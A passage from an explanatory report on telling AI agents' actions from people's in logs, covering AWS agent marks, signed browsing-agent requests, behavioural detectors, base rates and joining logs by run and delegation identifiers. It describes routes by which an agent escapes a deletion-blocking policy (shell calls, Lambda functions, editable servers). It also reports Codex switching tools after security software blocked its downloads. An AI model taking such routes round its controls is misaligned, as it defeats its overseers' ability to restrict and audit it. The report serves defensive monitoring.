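Coding agents can usually run shell commands. If Dana's agent runs Amazon's command-line tool, the request goes directly to the database with her credentials, bypassing the managed server that would add the keys. The deletion that the policy blocked through that server then succeeds. AWS acknowledges this and names Claude Code and its own Kiro as agents that can use both routes.

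AWS suggests limiting the role behind the credentials, because a role that cannot delete rows cannot do so by either route. But if Dana shares that role with her agent, she loses the permission too, which the mark was meant to prevent. AWS also suggests removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that need only the MCP server. This works well for an agent that answers questions about cloud costs, but less well for a coding agent, which needs a shell to run tests.

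The access key from 14:06 widens this gap. If the agent created the key through the managed server, the record of its creation is marked, but any request the agent later sends directly with the key is not.

A company can also lose the mark by running its own MCP server. AWS offers some servers as code that customers install. These don't add the two keys, and neither do servers that customers write themselves. If a company says it uses "the AWS MCP servers", its agents' requests may or may not carry the mark. AWS now recommends that people who build production software with coding agents use the newer Agent Toolkit, which includes the keys.

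Pico's *AWS marked the agent traffic* describes the remaining gap, which is harder to notice. An agent uses the managed server to start a function in Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. The request to start the function has the mark, but the policy allows it because it is not a deletion. The function then deletes the data under its own role, and the policy does not block this request because it has no mark.

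Pico's post promotes a commercial product for tracking agents, but AWS's documentation supports its point that the function's requests are unmarked. The documentation defines the mark in terms of requests that a service forwards for the original caller, and it states that a closely related key, `aws:CalledVia`, is absent when a service acts under its own role. Pico expects the same result from other services that run customers' code, including build jobs and data-processing jobs. One remedy is to block marked requests that would start any function able to delete customer data. Pico suggests denying the function's own role permission to delete data, but because the function's requests are unmarked, this would stop everyone who relies on the function from using it to delete data.

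Suppose that Dana's company has data event logging but no policy based on the mark. The agent deletes the rows through the managed server, creates the key from its shell and opens the firewall through a Lambda function. The log would contain:

| Time | Identity | Mark | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | dana | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com | Delete rows |
| 14:06 | dana | none | Create access key |
| 14:07 | dana | none | Deploy release |
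| 14:08 | dana | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com | Start network function |
| 14:08 | network function's role | none | Open firewall rule |

The deletion is now easy to attribute. The firewall rule is traceable if somebody connects the last two lines, but the new key looks exactly like Dana's own deployment.

### Session names and tags on self-managed servers

A company that runs its own MCP server can add marks by changing the server's code. Before calling other services, the server uses an AWS operation called AssumeRole to get temporary credentials for a role. It can name the resulting session and attach tags such as `AccessType: AI`, which policies can then test much as they test the managed servers' keys. In the same operation, the server can attach a session policy that limits the role's permissions for that session, for example to reading only.

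CloudTrail records the tags in its entry for the AssumeRole call, and the session name appears in the identity field of later calls. An investigator can find the agent's sessions by their tags, then search the log for later calls with those session names. AWS's sample code gives every session the same name, which is of little help if twenty engineers use the server. A name such as `dana-coding-agent-7-run-12` would identify the person, the agent and the run, which is more than the managed servers' keys contain.

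These marks are easier to falsify, though. AWS points out that the program calling AssumeRole sets the tags, so a company has to trust that nobody has modified the server. If the server runs on Dana's laptop, her agent may be able to edit its code or use the underlying credentials directly. The tags are much better evidence if the server runs on another machine, with credentials the agent cannot read. The Lambda problem remains, because a function that runs under its own role does not inherit the tags of the session that started it.

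### An audit trail with both names

Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains how the company's software for monitoring computer systems records the actions of its built-in AI agents in an audit log. When one of these agents acts for a user, the log puts the agent's details in the `@usr` fields and the person's in the `@delegator` fields. Another field shows whether the agent worked in "interactive" mode, with a user present who approved the action, or in "autonomous" mode, in response to a system trigger. The AWS mark doesn't name the agent or show whether a user approved the action.

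This layout can mislead an investigator, because a search for Dana's user ID in the usual field finds only what she did directly. To find what her agents did for her, the investigator must also search for her ID in the delegator field. In AWS, by contrast, a CloudTrail search for Dana returns her own actions mixed with the agent's direct and forwarded calls, which the investigator then has to separate. Token exchange is closer to AWS in this respect because it keeps the person as the subject.

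Datadog has introduced the fields agent by agent, and coverage is incomplete:

| Agent or route | What the audit trail shows |
|---|---|
| Bits SRE | Mode and any delegating user for most actions |
| Bits Chat, full page | Mode and requesting user |
| Bits Chat, inline panel | Neither yet |
| Bits Security Analyst | Autonomous mode, with no delegating user |
| Agents made with Bits Agent Builder | Neither yet |
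| Any action through Datadog's MCP server | A field marking the call as MCP |
| Third-party or customer-built agents | Nothing to separate them from ordinary use of a key or token |

Datadog can name its own agents because it runs them. Dana's coding agent belongs to the last row of the table if it uses her Datadog API key. If it connects through Datadog's MCP server instead, the entry includes `is_mcp_call` and links to other events from the same session. AWS provides roughly the same information.

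### Signed requests from browsing agents

AWS and Datadog control the servers that add their marks. A browsing agent visits websites that may have no relationship with its vendor, so the agent has to identify itself. Web Bot Auth is a project to let it do so with HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. In the usual case it works like this:

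1. The agent's vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent's browser uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request. It adds the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and a header called `Signature-Agent` that points to the vendor's domain.
3. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
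4. If the signature is valid, the website can log the address of the keys as the agent's identifier and apply whatever rules it likes.

Simon Willison, a software developer, published the headers of a request that ChatGPT agent sent in August 2025. Its `Signature-Agent` header pointed to chatgpt.com, and the signature expired after an hour. The usual line describing the visitor's browser named an ordinary browser on a Mac, so a log that kept only that line would not have shown that an agent sent the request.

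If Dana logs in to a website inside such an agent's browser, her cookie identifies her and the signature identifies the vendor's agent. A site that records both has a subject and an actor for each request. It could also refuse signed requests that carry her cookie while still accepting the unsigned requests she makes herself.

The signature does not show that Dana authorised the agent. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of the protocol and advise against keys tied to individual people because websites could use them for tracking. All of ChatGPT agent's users therefore share one identifier. Cloudflare's public directory of bots gives the address of the agent's keys and lists its access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does (Cloudflare Radar, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*).

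How closely a signature is tied to an action depends on what it covers. The protocol requires it to cover the website's name but not the page or the type of request. Anyone who captures a request with only this minimum coverage can reuse its signature for a different action on that site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The request that Willison published was better protected, because its signature also covered the path and the type of request. It did not cover the body, where a web form usually puts the details of a change. For the signature to be good evidence that an agent deleted a particular record, the agent would also have to sign a digest of the body, which the protocol allows but does not require.

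### How many agents sign their requests

The protocol has been a working document of an IETF group since 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's page for Meunier and Major's draft. It is not yet a standard, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027.

Some large companies already use signatures to identify agents' requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* confirms that the browser signs its outbound requests, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", a category Cloudflare recognises by their signatures. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, adds that Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent and that Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check them. The explainer is weaker evidence than the companies' own documents.

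None of these sources gives the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that some of them do not identify themselves at all, and a website cannot recognise those through a voluntary scheme. An agent that normally signs its requests could also stop. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

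### What a missing mark means

In all these designs, a mark shows that an agent was present, or at least that the request came by a route meant for agents, but a missing mark does not show that a person acted. Meunier and Major state in their draft that a website cannot tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is human or automated. The same applies to a CloudTrail record without `invokedBy` and to a Datadog entry without a delegator.

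A mark is also weaker evidence that an AI model was involved than a label such as "AI-driven" implies. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity. Dana could write a script that calls the managed MCP server and deletes the rows with no model involved. The log would then show the agent's mark on deletions she had chosen and programmed herself, which matters if she later blames the agent.

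A missing mark becomes more informative as a company closes the routes that add no mark. If Dana's agent had no shell, could not read any keys and could reach AWS only through the managed server, an unmarked request under her name probably did not come directly from the agent. It could still have come from a function the agent started, another program on her laptop or a thief with her credentials. The investigator needs to know which routes the agent could use at the time before treating a missing mark as a sign that Dana acted.

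## Recognising an agent from its behaviour when nothing marks it

When a request has no mark and the token identifies only Dana, an investigator can still look for traces of how the request was made. Her laptop may have recorded which program started the command, a website may have recorded how the pointer moved, and the service may have recorded when and from where each request arrived. The investigator can infer from these traces who acted, but may wrongly blame Dana for the agent's action or the agent for hers.

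### On the computer: which program started the command

Almost every program on a computer starts because another program, its parent, launched it. The chain from a command back through its parents is its process ancestry. Companies often install endpoint security software on laptops, and this software typically records each launch with its time, user, command text and parent. If Dana's agent did all its work through shell commands, the record might look like this:

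```
terminal window
├─ shell
│   └─ deployment tool              14:07  deploy release
└─ shell
    └─ coding agent
        └─ shell
            ├─ database client      14:05  delete rows
            ├─ cloud command tool   14:06  create access key
            └─ cloud command tool   14:08  open firewall rule
```

The software follows the chain upwards from a command and attributes the command to the agent if it finds a known agent program on the way. The terminal window at the top doesn't show whether Dana or the agent ran the command, because Dana started the agent from there too. Once somebody has matched the laptop's records to the cloud's, this method would identify the agent as the creator of the access key, which AWS's log didn't mark as the agent's work.

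A single event looks the same whether an agent or a person caused it, and the difference appears only in the chain of processes that led to it. Monitoring software has to follow the whole chain, because an agent's commands start further commands. The security company Sysdig describes one response from a coding agent that led to 64 program launches, in a tree several levels deep. Elastic, which also sells security software, warns that endpoint tools cannot distinguish an agent's work from the developer's. In one case on a Mac, however, Elastic traced ordinary-looking process, file and network events to a coding agent as their parent process.

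*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines a week of Windows records from customers' machines in June 2026. It covers activity started directly or indirectly by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents triggered rules written to catch intruders, and rules against credential theft made up 56% of the blocks, counted by machine. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use. After Sophos's software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to another such tool. An analyst who saw only the commands might well have suspected a human intruder. Sophos gives percentages but not totals, and it does not report how often its software attributed a command to the wrong party.

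Ancestry has several weak points:

- **Unknown programs.** An agent that somebody wrote in a few dozen lines of Python appears in the record as Python. The software recognises it only if it has other information about the script.
- **Shared parents.** Some coding agents run inside a code editor, which may also contain the terminal where Dana types. If the record only shows that the editor started a shell, it does not show which of them used it.
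- **Delayed actions.** If the agent schedules a job for the night, the system's scheduler starts it, and the agent may not appear in the chain.
- **Commands typed into the agent.** Some coding agents let the user run a shell command from the agent's own prompt. The chain then contains the agent, although Dana chose the command.

A company that doesn't know which agent programs its employees use can't recognise them by the shape of the process tree, as Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI*. An agent typically keeps an encrypted connection open to a model and runs commands between messages. If the model is replaced with a package index (a catalogue of software to download), the result is an ordinary automation script with the same process tree and connections. Canale and Soulis call the two programs behavioural twins. A detector that looks only at behaviour the twins share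 must flag both or neither.

Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Two rules based on process trees and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of AI models, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. They consider the test too small to rank detectors, but it supports combining process ancestry with the identity of the remote service.

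Their detector scans once an hour, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. Hourly scans are useful for finding out which agents a company has, but attributing a particular deletion, such as one at 14:05, requires a continuous record of program launches.

### On the computer: whether anyone touched the keyboard

The operating system can also report when somebody last pressed a key or moved the mouse. Software can record the time of each keystroke and the active window without recording which key was pressed. Dana probably typed a terminal command if several keystrokes came just before it, and probably did not if nobody had touched the keyboard for two minutes.

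The rule works less well when Dana and the agent work at the same time. She may be typing an email while the agent deletes rows, so the software has to check which window received the input. Many agents also ask for approval before they run a command. Dana presses a key to approve a command the agent wrote, it starts a moment later, and the record looks as if she had entered it herself.

A lack of keyboard input is ambiguous too. A long script can run its last command an hour after Dana started it. She may also have given the agent its task from her phone. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, acknowledges that prompts sent from another device leave a gap in attribution. Keyboard input is therefore best used to support or question what the ancestry shows.

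### In the browser: pointer, typing and automation traces

A website has no access to the process tree on a visitor's computer, but a script in its pages can record pointer positions, key presses, scrolling and clicks, along with the time of each. A detector turns these records into measurements, such as the average gap between keystrokes or the curvature of the pointer's path. A classifier trained on sessions of known origin then labels a new session as a person's or an agent's, depending on which it more closely resembles.

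Agents can move the pointer and enter text very differently from people. In the experiments for *FP-Agent*, people moved the pointer continuously between targets, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. Three of the seven agents pasted text into fields, and one normally filled them in directly. The other three typed with average gaps of between 1 and 10 milliseconds, far faster and more evenly than the human participants. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Signals* (2025) compares mouse traces from ChatGPT's agent and a person clicking on scattered boxes. The agent's trace consists of straight lines, and the person's is much messier. HUMAN sells bot detection and offers this as an illustration, without error rates.

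The way agents enter text varies between agents and possibly between versions of one agent. In *FP-Agent*, ChatGPT's agent pasted its text, but in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) it entered text one character at a time. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, found that Perplexity's agent triggered paste events and Claude's did not. A rule that treats pasting as the sign of an agent would therefore miss some agents and flag the many people who paste.

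A website can also check for traces of the software that controls the browser. The browser property `navigator.webdriver` is normally true when a program is in control. Some agents add their own elements to every page they open or bring their own browser extension. HUMAN found that all the agents it examined used at least one of three common automation tools, Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer. Developers use the same tools to test websites, so these traces show that a program controlled the browser, but not that an AI model chose the actions. An element that only one agent adds is more specific evidence of that agent, but only for as long as its vendor keeps adding it.

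### At the service: timing, order, software and origin

A service that programs call directly, such as Dana's database, can record the time and order of requests, the kind of client and the network address, but it receives no pointer movements.

A detector can use **request timing**, meaning the gaps between requests and how much they vary. An agent often sends a burst of requests, then pauses while the model decides the next step. Kang and colleagues tested timing alone and correctly identified 86% of sessions overall, but did poorly on people, with an F1 score of 0.54. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1. Timing also helps little early in a session, because a detector needs many requests to estimate a pattern. In Dana's incident, any busy engineer could have taken four actions in four minutes. If the deletion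 arrived as thousands of small requests within seconds, that would show only that a program sent them.

To spot an agent, a service could look for a refused request followed at once by a modified one. In the Sophos case, when the security software blocked a command, Codex tried a variation and later another tool. This pattern helps to tell agents from simple scripts, which tend to stop or repeat the same request. It is less useful for telling agents from people, because engineers who are troubleshooting also try one thing after another, as do intruders. Sophos does not measure how often such a rule would be wrong.

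A detector can often identify the program making a request by how it opens an encrypted connection. The program first lists the encryption methods and options it supports, and the detector can compare the list and its order with known examples. It can also check whether the request's headers are consistent with the browser they name. These signals distinguish a browser from a simple script fairly well, but they are of little use when an agent drives the same browser or runs the same command-line tool as its user.

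**Network origin.** A detector looks up who owns the IP address a request came from. A data centre suggests a cloud-based agent, while a home or office connection suggests a person. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that agents on a user's machine share the user's address and often the characteristics of the user's encrypted connections. They also found that some cloud agents did not appear to come from data centres. Conversely, a person working on a company's remote desktop may appear to be in a data centre.

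### Scripts, accessibility tools and pasted commands

Several ordinary ways of using a computer resemble an agent on some signals and not on others:

| What happened | Process ancestry | Keyboard and pointer | Request timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana runs her own script | Terminal, no agent | One typed command, then many actions without input | Fast and regular, like a program |
| Dana dictates or uses voice control | Usually no agent | Few keystrokes, text arrives in whole phrases | Ordinary |
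| Dana pastes a command | Terminal, no agent | A paste where typing would be | Ordinary |
| Dana runs a script the agent wrote | Terminal, no agent | Typed by Dana | Like a program |
| Dana approves the agent's command | Agent | A key press just before | Depends on the task |

In the first three rows, ancestry gives the right answer where at least one other signal points to a program. The fourth row has no single right answer, because Dana ran the script but the agent decided what it does. An investigator would have to find out who created the file and whether Dana had read it.

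Detectors need particular care with people who use accessibility tools, because false alarms do not fall on people at random. Someone who uses a screen reader may never move the pointer, and someone who dictates may hardly ever press a key. A detector that flags 1% of human sessions on average could flag nearly all of theirs. *FP-Agent* used undergraduates as its human sample and notes that they do not represent the full range of human behaviour. A website that blocks visitors based on pointer movements needs to offer another way to get in.

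### How well detectors have done in tests

Four studies from 2026 compared agents with people, using purpose-built websites or existing recordings. *FP-Agent* had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Kang and colleagues sent six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers through a set of test pages. Fayolle and colleagues compared their own manual visits to test sites with visits by six agents and several older automation tools. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded Claude doing ten kinds of web task through Playwright and compared it with existing recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

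| Study | Agent data | Human data | Best result | Tested on agents absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 1.00 | No |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 runs each | 30 people | 100% accuracy | No |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, some in several configurations | Researchers' visits from two laptops | 99.3% accuracy | No |
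| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, 1,025 sessions | Public CAPTCHA recordings | No agent missed in 30 runs | Only with detectors that had seen no agents |

The tests behind the near-perfect scores are too small to show whether a detector wrongly flags one person in a hundred or one in a thousand, and that difference matters a great deal on a busy service. *FP-Agent* set aside a fifth of its data for testing, which leaves about 109 human sessions. Its best classifier made no errors on them, but a detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. With the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study, a detector that wrongly flags nearly 10% of people would have the same chance of making no errors.

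The choice of equipment can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Kang and colleagues had participants use a laptop belonging to the research team, to protect their privacy. A classifier that identifies people by their encrypted connections may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. To check for this, they removed the measurements most likely to reveal the source. The F1 score for identifying people from connection data alone fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score for all signals together stayed at 1.00.

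Agents are harder to recognise in unfamiliar situations. When *FP-Agent* trained its classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser characteristics such as fonts and screen size raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, those characteristics came from the same agents on the same machines in training and testing, so they might not help recognise a new agent.

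Choudhary and colleagues come closest to testing detectors on unfamiliar agents. They trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots, then tested them on agents, which were not in the training data. Three of the detectors classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, and the fourth detected every agent session. When the researchers added examples of agents to the training data, the detectors missed none. This suggests that a company should not rely on an older bot detector to find agents. However, the retrained detectors were tested on only one model, Claude, and one way of controlling the browser.

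The study's detectors relied on the way Playwright produces mouse events, which differs from the way a physical mouse does. The researchers had expected agents to reveal themselves through a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting, but the detectors still caught every agent when all four measurements of that rhythm were removed. The result is therefore better evidence that detectors can recognise automation than that they can recognise AI.

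In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested unfamiliar agents more thoroughly, but they were trying to identify which AI model was behind a session already known to be automated. They used 14 models and left each one out of training in turn, to see whether the classifier would recognise it as new. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored only somewhat above 0.6 for most models, and as low as 0.38 for one model on one set of tasks. When trained with one browser-control program and tested with another, it did little better than chance at naming the model. Agents may well differ from people more, and more consistently, than models differ from each other, but a detector's score on familiar agents is still a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

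### What a flag means when agents are rare

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of agent requests and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies. How far to trust a flag depends on how many of the requests come from agents in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate. Out of 10,000 requests:

| | Agents make 5% of requests | Agents make 1% of requests |
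|---|---|---|
| Agent requests | 500 | 100 |
| Agent requests flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Human requests | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Human requests flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 475 of 570, or 83% | 95 of 194, or 49% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second column there are so many more human requests that 1% of them outnumber the agent requests it catches. If *d* is the share of agent requests the detector catches, *f* the share of human requests it wrongly flags and *p* the share of all requests that agents make, the share of flags that are right is:

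*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A base rate of 1% is realistic in some places. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) puts fully autonomous agents at no more than 1% of respondents on most online research platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark by Can Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of respondents on the research platform Prolific passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of agent runs. If 1% of respondents were agents, 198 people and 83 agents out of every 10,000 respondents would fail the check, so about 70% of those who failed would be people.

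The base rate is high in Dana's case, where the agent performed three of the four actions in her log. If agents make 75% of requests, more than 99% of the illustrative detector's flags are right. Its misses matter more at this base rate, because about 13% of the requests it does not flag would still come from the agent, and an investigator could not safely treat an unflagged action as Dana's. A company therefore needs to estimate the base rate for the account and period it is investigating, because an average over all its users would be misleading.

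A detector that catches every agent is useless if it also flags every person. Choudhary and colleagues found that a classifier using one measurement labelled every session an agent. Only a third of their test sessions came from agents, so only a third of its flags were right. Anyone buying a detector should ask how often it wrongly flags people as well as how many agents it catches. How sure a company must be before it stops an agent also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

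### Why two signals may be no better than one

Suppose a company adds a second detector with the same illustrative rates and acts only if both flag a request. If their errors are independent, both will flag 90.25% of agent requests (0.95 × 0.95) and only 0.01% of human ones (0.01 × 0.01). If agents make 1% of requests, the share of flags that are correct rises from 49% to 99%, but the share of agent requests missed also rises, from 5% to 9.75%.

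Two detectors are independent here if a person wrongly flagged by one is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged by the other. Often they are not. Someone who dictates text types little and moves the pointer little, so detectors based on typing and on pointer movement are both likely to flag that person. If the second detector also flags half of the people the first wrongly flagged, and the detectors' errors on agents are still independent, only about 65% of the flags they agree on are correct. If both detectors make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing.

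The results of Fayolle and colleagues show both sides of this. Their classifier had to identify which tool, or whether a person, had made each visit:

| Signals used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection alone | 45% |
| Network address alone | 60% |
| Both | 81% |
| Both, plus browser characteristics | 99% |

The network address and the encrypted connection together identified the cloud-based agents without error. They did not reliably distinguish between the programs that ran on the researchers' own laptops, because these shared the same network and similar software. Browser characteristics resolved most of these errors because they came from a different source.

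For recognising an agent on an employee's laptop, process ancestry and the identity of the remote service are a better pair of signals than typing and pointer movement. Dana's script might look like an agent in its timing and lack of keyboard input, but it would not descend from an agent program or connect to an AI model. Adding more signals of speed and regularity, even ten of them, would mostly repeat the mistake of taking her script for an agent.

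### The objection that this also watches employees

Records that help identify an agent also describe the person working beside it. They can show when Dana was at her desk, which programs she used and how quickly she typed. An employer that collects them to catch agents could later use them to judge her work. Behavioural data can also identify people who thought they were anonymous. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 users in which browsing behaviour removed 78–85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a new session.

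For process records, a company can answer much of this objection by limiting what it keeps. Software on the laptop can check the ancestry of each new program, send on records only of those that descend from a known agent, and discard the rest. The company would then have records of the agent's actions at 14:05, 14:06 and 14:08, but not of Dana's deployment or anything else she did that afternoon. Canale and Soulis also limited their detector, which reads no content and blocks nothing. When it finds an agent, it shows users a notice that they must acknowledge.

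The restriction makes Dana's own actions harder to identify. If the company keeps no record of her commands, the only sign that she made the deployment is its absence from the agent's record. This sign is reliable only if the list of agent programs is complete. Even the agent's record can contain private material, such as a password in a command or the text of Dana's instructions. DTEX advertises that its product captures the content of prompts, which goes well beyond showing which program started a command.

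A detector that uses typing rhythm or pointer movement has to measure people as well as agents to tell them apart, so a company cannot limit this collection to agent programs. It could keep only a record of whether anyone used the keyboard in the seconds before a command, and delete the timings. On its own laptops, the company can usually get better evidence from process ancestry, the chain of programs that launched the command, so it has little reason to record how its employees type.

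## Joining separate logs into a record of who did what

The process record on Dana's laptop can show that her agent started a command at 14:05, but not what the command did to the customer table. The other logs are also incomplete. The agent's log contains Dana's task and each tool call (a request by the model to use a tool). The authorization server's log shows which token the server issued, for whom, and to which client. The database's log shows 40,000 deleted rows under Dana's name. To establish that the agent deleted them, an investigator has to match entries across these logs, which is easy only when the entries share an identifier.

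### Carrying an identifier from the task to its effect

If Dana's company had prepared for such an investigation, the join would work as follows:

1. At 14:00 the program that runs the agent creates a run identifier, `run-12`, and logs it with Dana's name and her task.
2. When the agent needs a token, the program sends `run-12` to the authorization server. The server logs it next to the token's own identifier and can also include it in the token. The token exchange standard has no field for a run, so the company has to define one.
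3. For each tool call, the program logs the run identifier, a number for the call and the parameters.
4. The service that receives the request gives it a request identifier, logs that identifier and returns it in the response. The program saves it next to the tool call. AWS services return such identifiers, and CloudTrail records them.
5. The investigator takes the request identifier from the database's entry for the deletion and searches for it in the agent's log. This leads to the tool call and the run, and from there to the token and Dana's task.

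The program around the model should handle the identifiers, because the model could leave one out or copy it wrongly. For Dana's incident, the joined record might look like this:

| Time | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Target's log | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | run-12, call 31, delete rows, request A81 | Token T5 for run-12 | dana, delete rows, request A81 | Request identifier |
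| 14:06 | run-12, call 32, create key, request B07 | Token T5 for run-12 | dana, create access key, request B07 | Request identifier |
| 14:07 | No entry | Token T6 for the deployment tool | dana, deploy release, request C44, token T6 | Token identifier |
| 14:08 | run-12, call 33, run network script | No entry | dana, open firewall rule, request D19 | Time only, uncertain |

In the last row, the agent ran a script that used a key from Dana's configuration files and discarded the service's response, so D19 appears in only one log. The request arrived two seconds after the script started, which suggests that the script sent it. But Dana's release was still running, and one of its steps could have used the same key. If the clocks on the laptop and the service differ by a few seconds, the request may even have arrived before the script started. If the text of the script or the laptop's process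 record still exists, it might show which of them sent the request.

A lost connection can cause the same problem even in a well-prepared system. The service may complete a deletion, but if its response never reaches the agent, the agent's log shows a failed call with no request identifier.

Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes a similar join for an agent that reads a file in Google Drive. The investigator connects the user's original consent, the permissions granted, the retrieval or refresh of the token, the agent's run identifier and the access to the file. Auth0 sells a service that stores such tokens and logs each retrieval. Auth0 also recommends attaching the run identifier to requests for human approval, which the user answers on a phone. If Dana's company required approval for deletions, the record of these requests would show whether she had approved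 the one at 14:05. Connecting the run to the file access still depends on Google, because the run identifier is of little use there unless Google's log records it.

### OpenTelemetry traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data systems record about their activity. Its traces automate part of joining the logs. A trace follows one piece of work through several programs and consists of spans, one for each operation. Every span has its own identifier and its parent's, and all the spans in a trace share a trace identifier. When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and its current span's identifier in a field called `traceparent`, and the second program records its work as a child of that span. In calls to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, this field goes in a part of the request called `_meta`, according to the protocol's documentation.

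OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out common names for what agents do. A span called `invoke_agent` covers a call to an agent, and `execute_tool` covers the use of a tool. Dana's afternoon could produce this trace:

```
invoke_agent coding-agent-7              14:00
├─ chat                                  model chooses a step
├─ execute_tool database client          14:05
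├─ execute_tool cloud command tool       14:06
└─ execute_tool network script           14:08
```

The conventions also have fields for agent and conversation identifiers, so an investigator can tell two agents or two sessions apart. Recording the messages sent to the model is optional. A company that doesn't record them will see that the agent used the database client, but not what Dana had asked for or what the agent had just read.

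These conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, marked them as in development and had made no official release by 21 August. The programme of Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption as uneven. Existing software is supposed to keep producing the older version by default, so two agents in one company may use different field names for the same thing. As of November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported that fitting the conventions to each new agent framework took substantial engineering time. The project was testing whether a team of agents could do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the results.

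A trace also ends at any service that does not record the trace identifier, and beyond that point the investigator must go back to using request identifiers. Gaps within a trace are hard to interpret. OpenTelemetry (2026) warned that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The agent's log has no entry for 14:07, which supports the view that Dana deployed the release, but only if the agent was still reporting then. A regular signal from the agent's program, sent even when the agent is idle, would help show whether it was.

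### Finding everything done under one task

Suppose Dana had given her agent two tasks at 14:00, to fix a billing fault and to clear out test data. The logs might show that the agent deleted the rows, but not which task it was working on. Separate run identifiers would help at first, but a retry may start a new run, and a sub-agent may have its own run identifier.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) calls each such grant of authority from a person to an agent a delegation. It proves that ordinary logs and traces are not, in general, enough to determine which delegation an action belongs to. If the records of two or more events have no delegation field, two different ways of dividing those events between two delegations produce identical logs, so nobody can tell from the logs which division is right. In one of the paper's examples, an agent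 takes five actions across a document service and Slack. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace gives five.

The proof follows almost directly from the missing field. It shows that better analysis afterwards cannot replace an identifier that nobody recorded at the time. An investigator's guesses may still usually be right. For example, a deletion in a table called "test" probably belongs to the task about test data.

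Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between the agent and its tools. For every call, the gateway writes a record with seven required fields:

| Field | Value for the deletion |
|---|---|
| `time` | 14:05 |
| `event_id` | event-9031 |
| `delegation_id` | delegation-204, Dana's task from 14:00 |
| `principal.user_id` | dana |
| `agent.agent_id` | coding-agent-7 |
| `tool.name` | customer-database |
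| `action.semantic` | delete |

The last field records each tool's actions in common terms, so that "commit", "edit" and "update" all become "write". Optional fields cover the trace, the resource and its sensitivity. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the new delegation can name its parent, much as nested actors do in a token, so one search finds both agents' actions. The gateway establishes the person, agent, time and delegation itself and treats any labels from the agent as untrusted. If it cannot identify the delegation for a call, it records it as unknown.

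With these records, an investigator can list everything that an agent and its sub-agents touched under one delegation, and see which of them performed each action and whether they shared anything outside the company. In Dana's case, a search for delegation-204 would return the agent's three actions and leave out her deployment, if every call went through the gateway. An agent with a shell may be able to bypass the gateway, as it can bypass AWS's managed MCP server.

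Mishra and Sharad tested how well investigators could do without the delegation field by simulating 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three workflows. Between 60% and 80% of the events had trace identifiers. The table shows the share of a delegation's events that each method found, giving the median across delegations, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

| Workflow | Trace identifiers only | Closeness in time | Traces, sessions, tools and time combined |
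|---|---|---|---|
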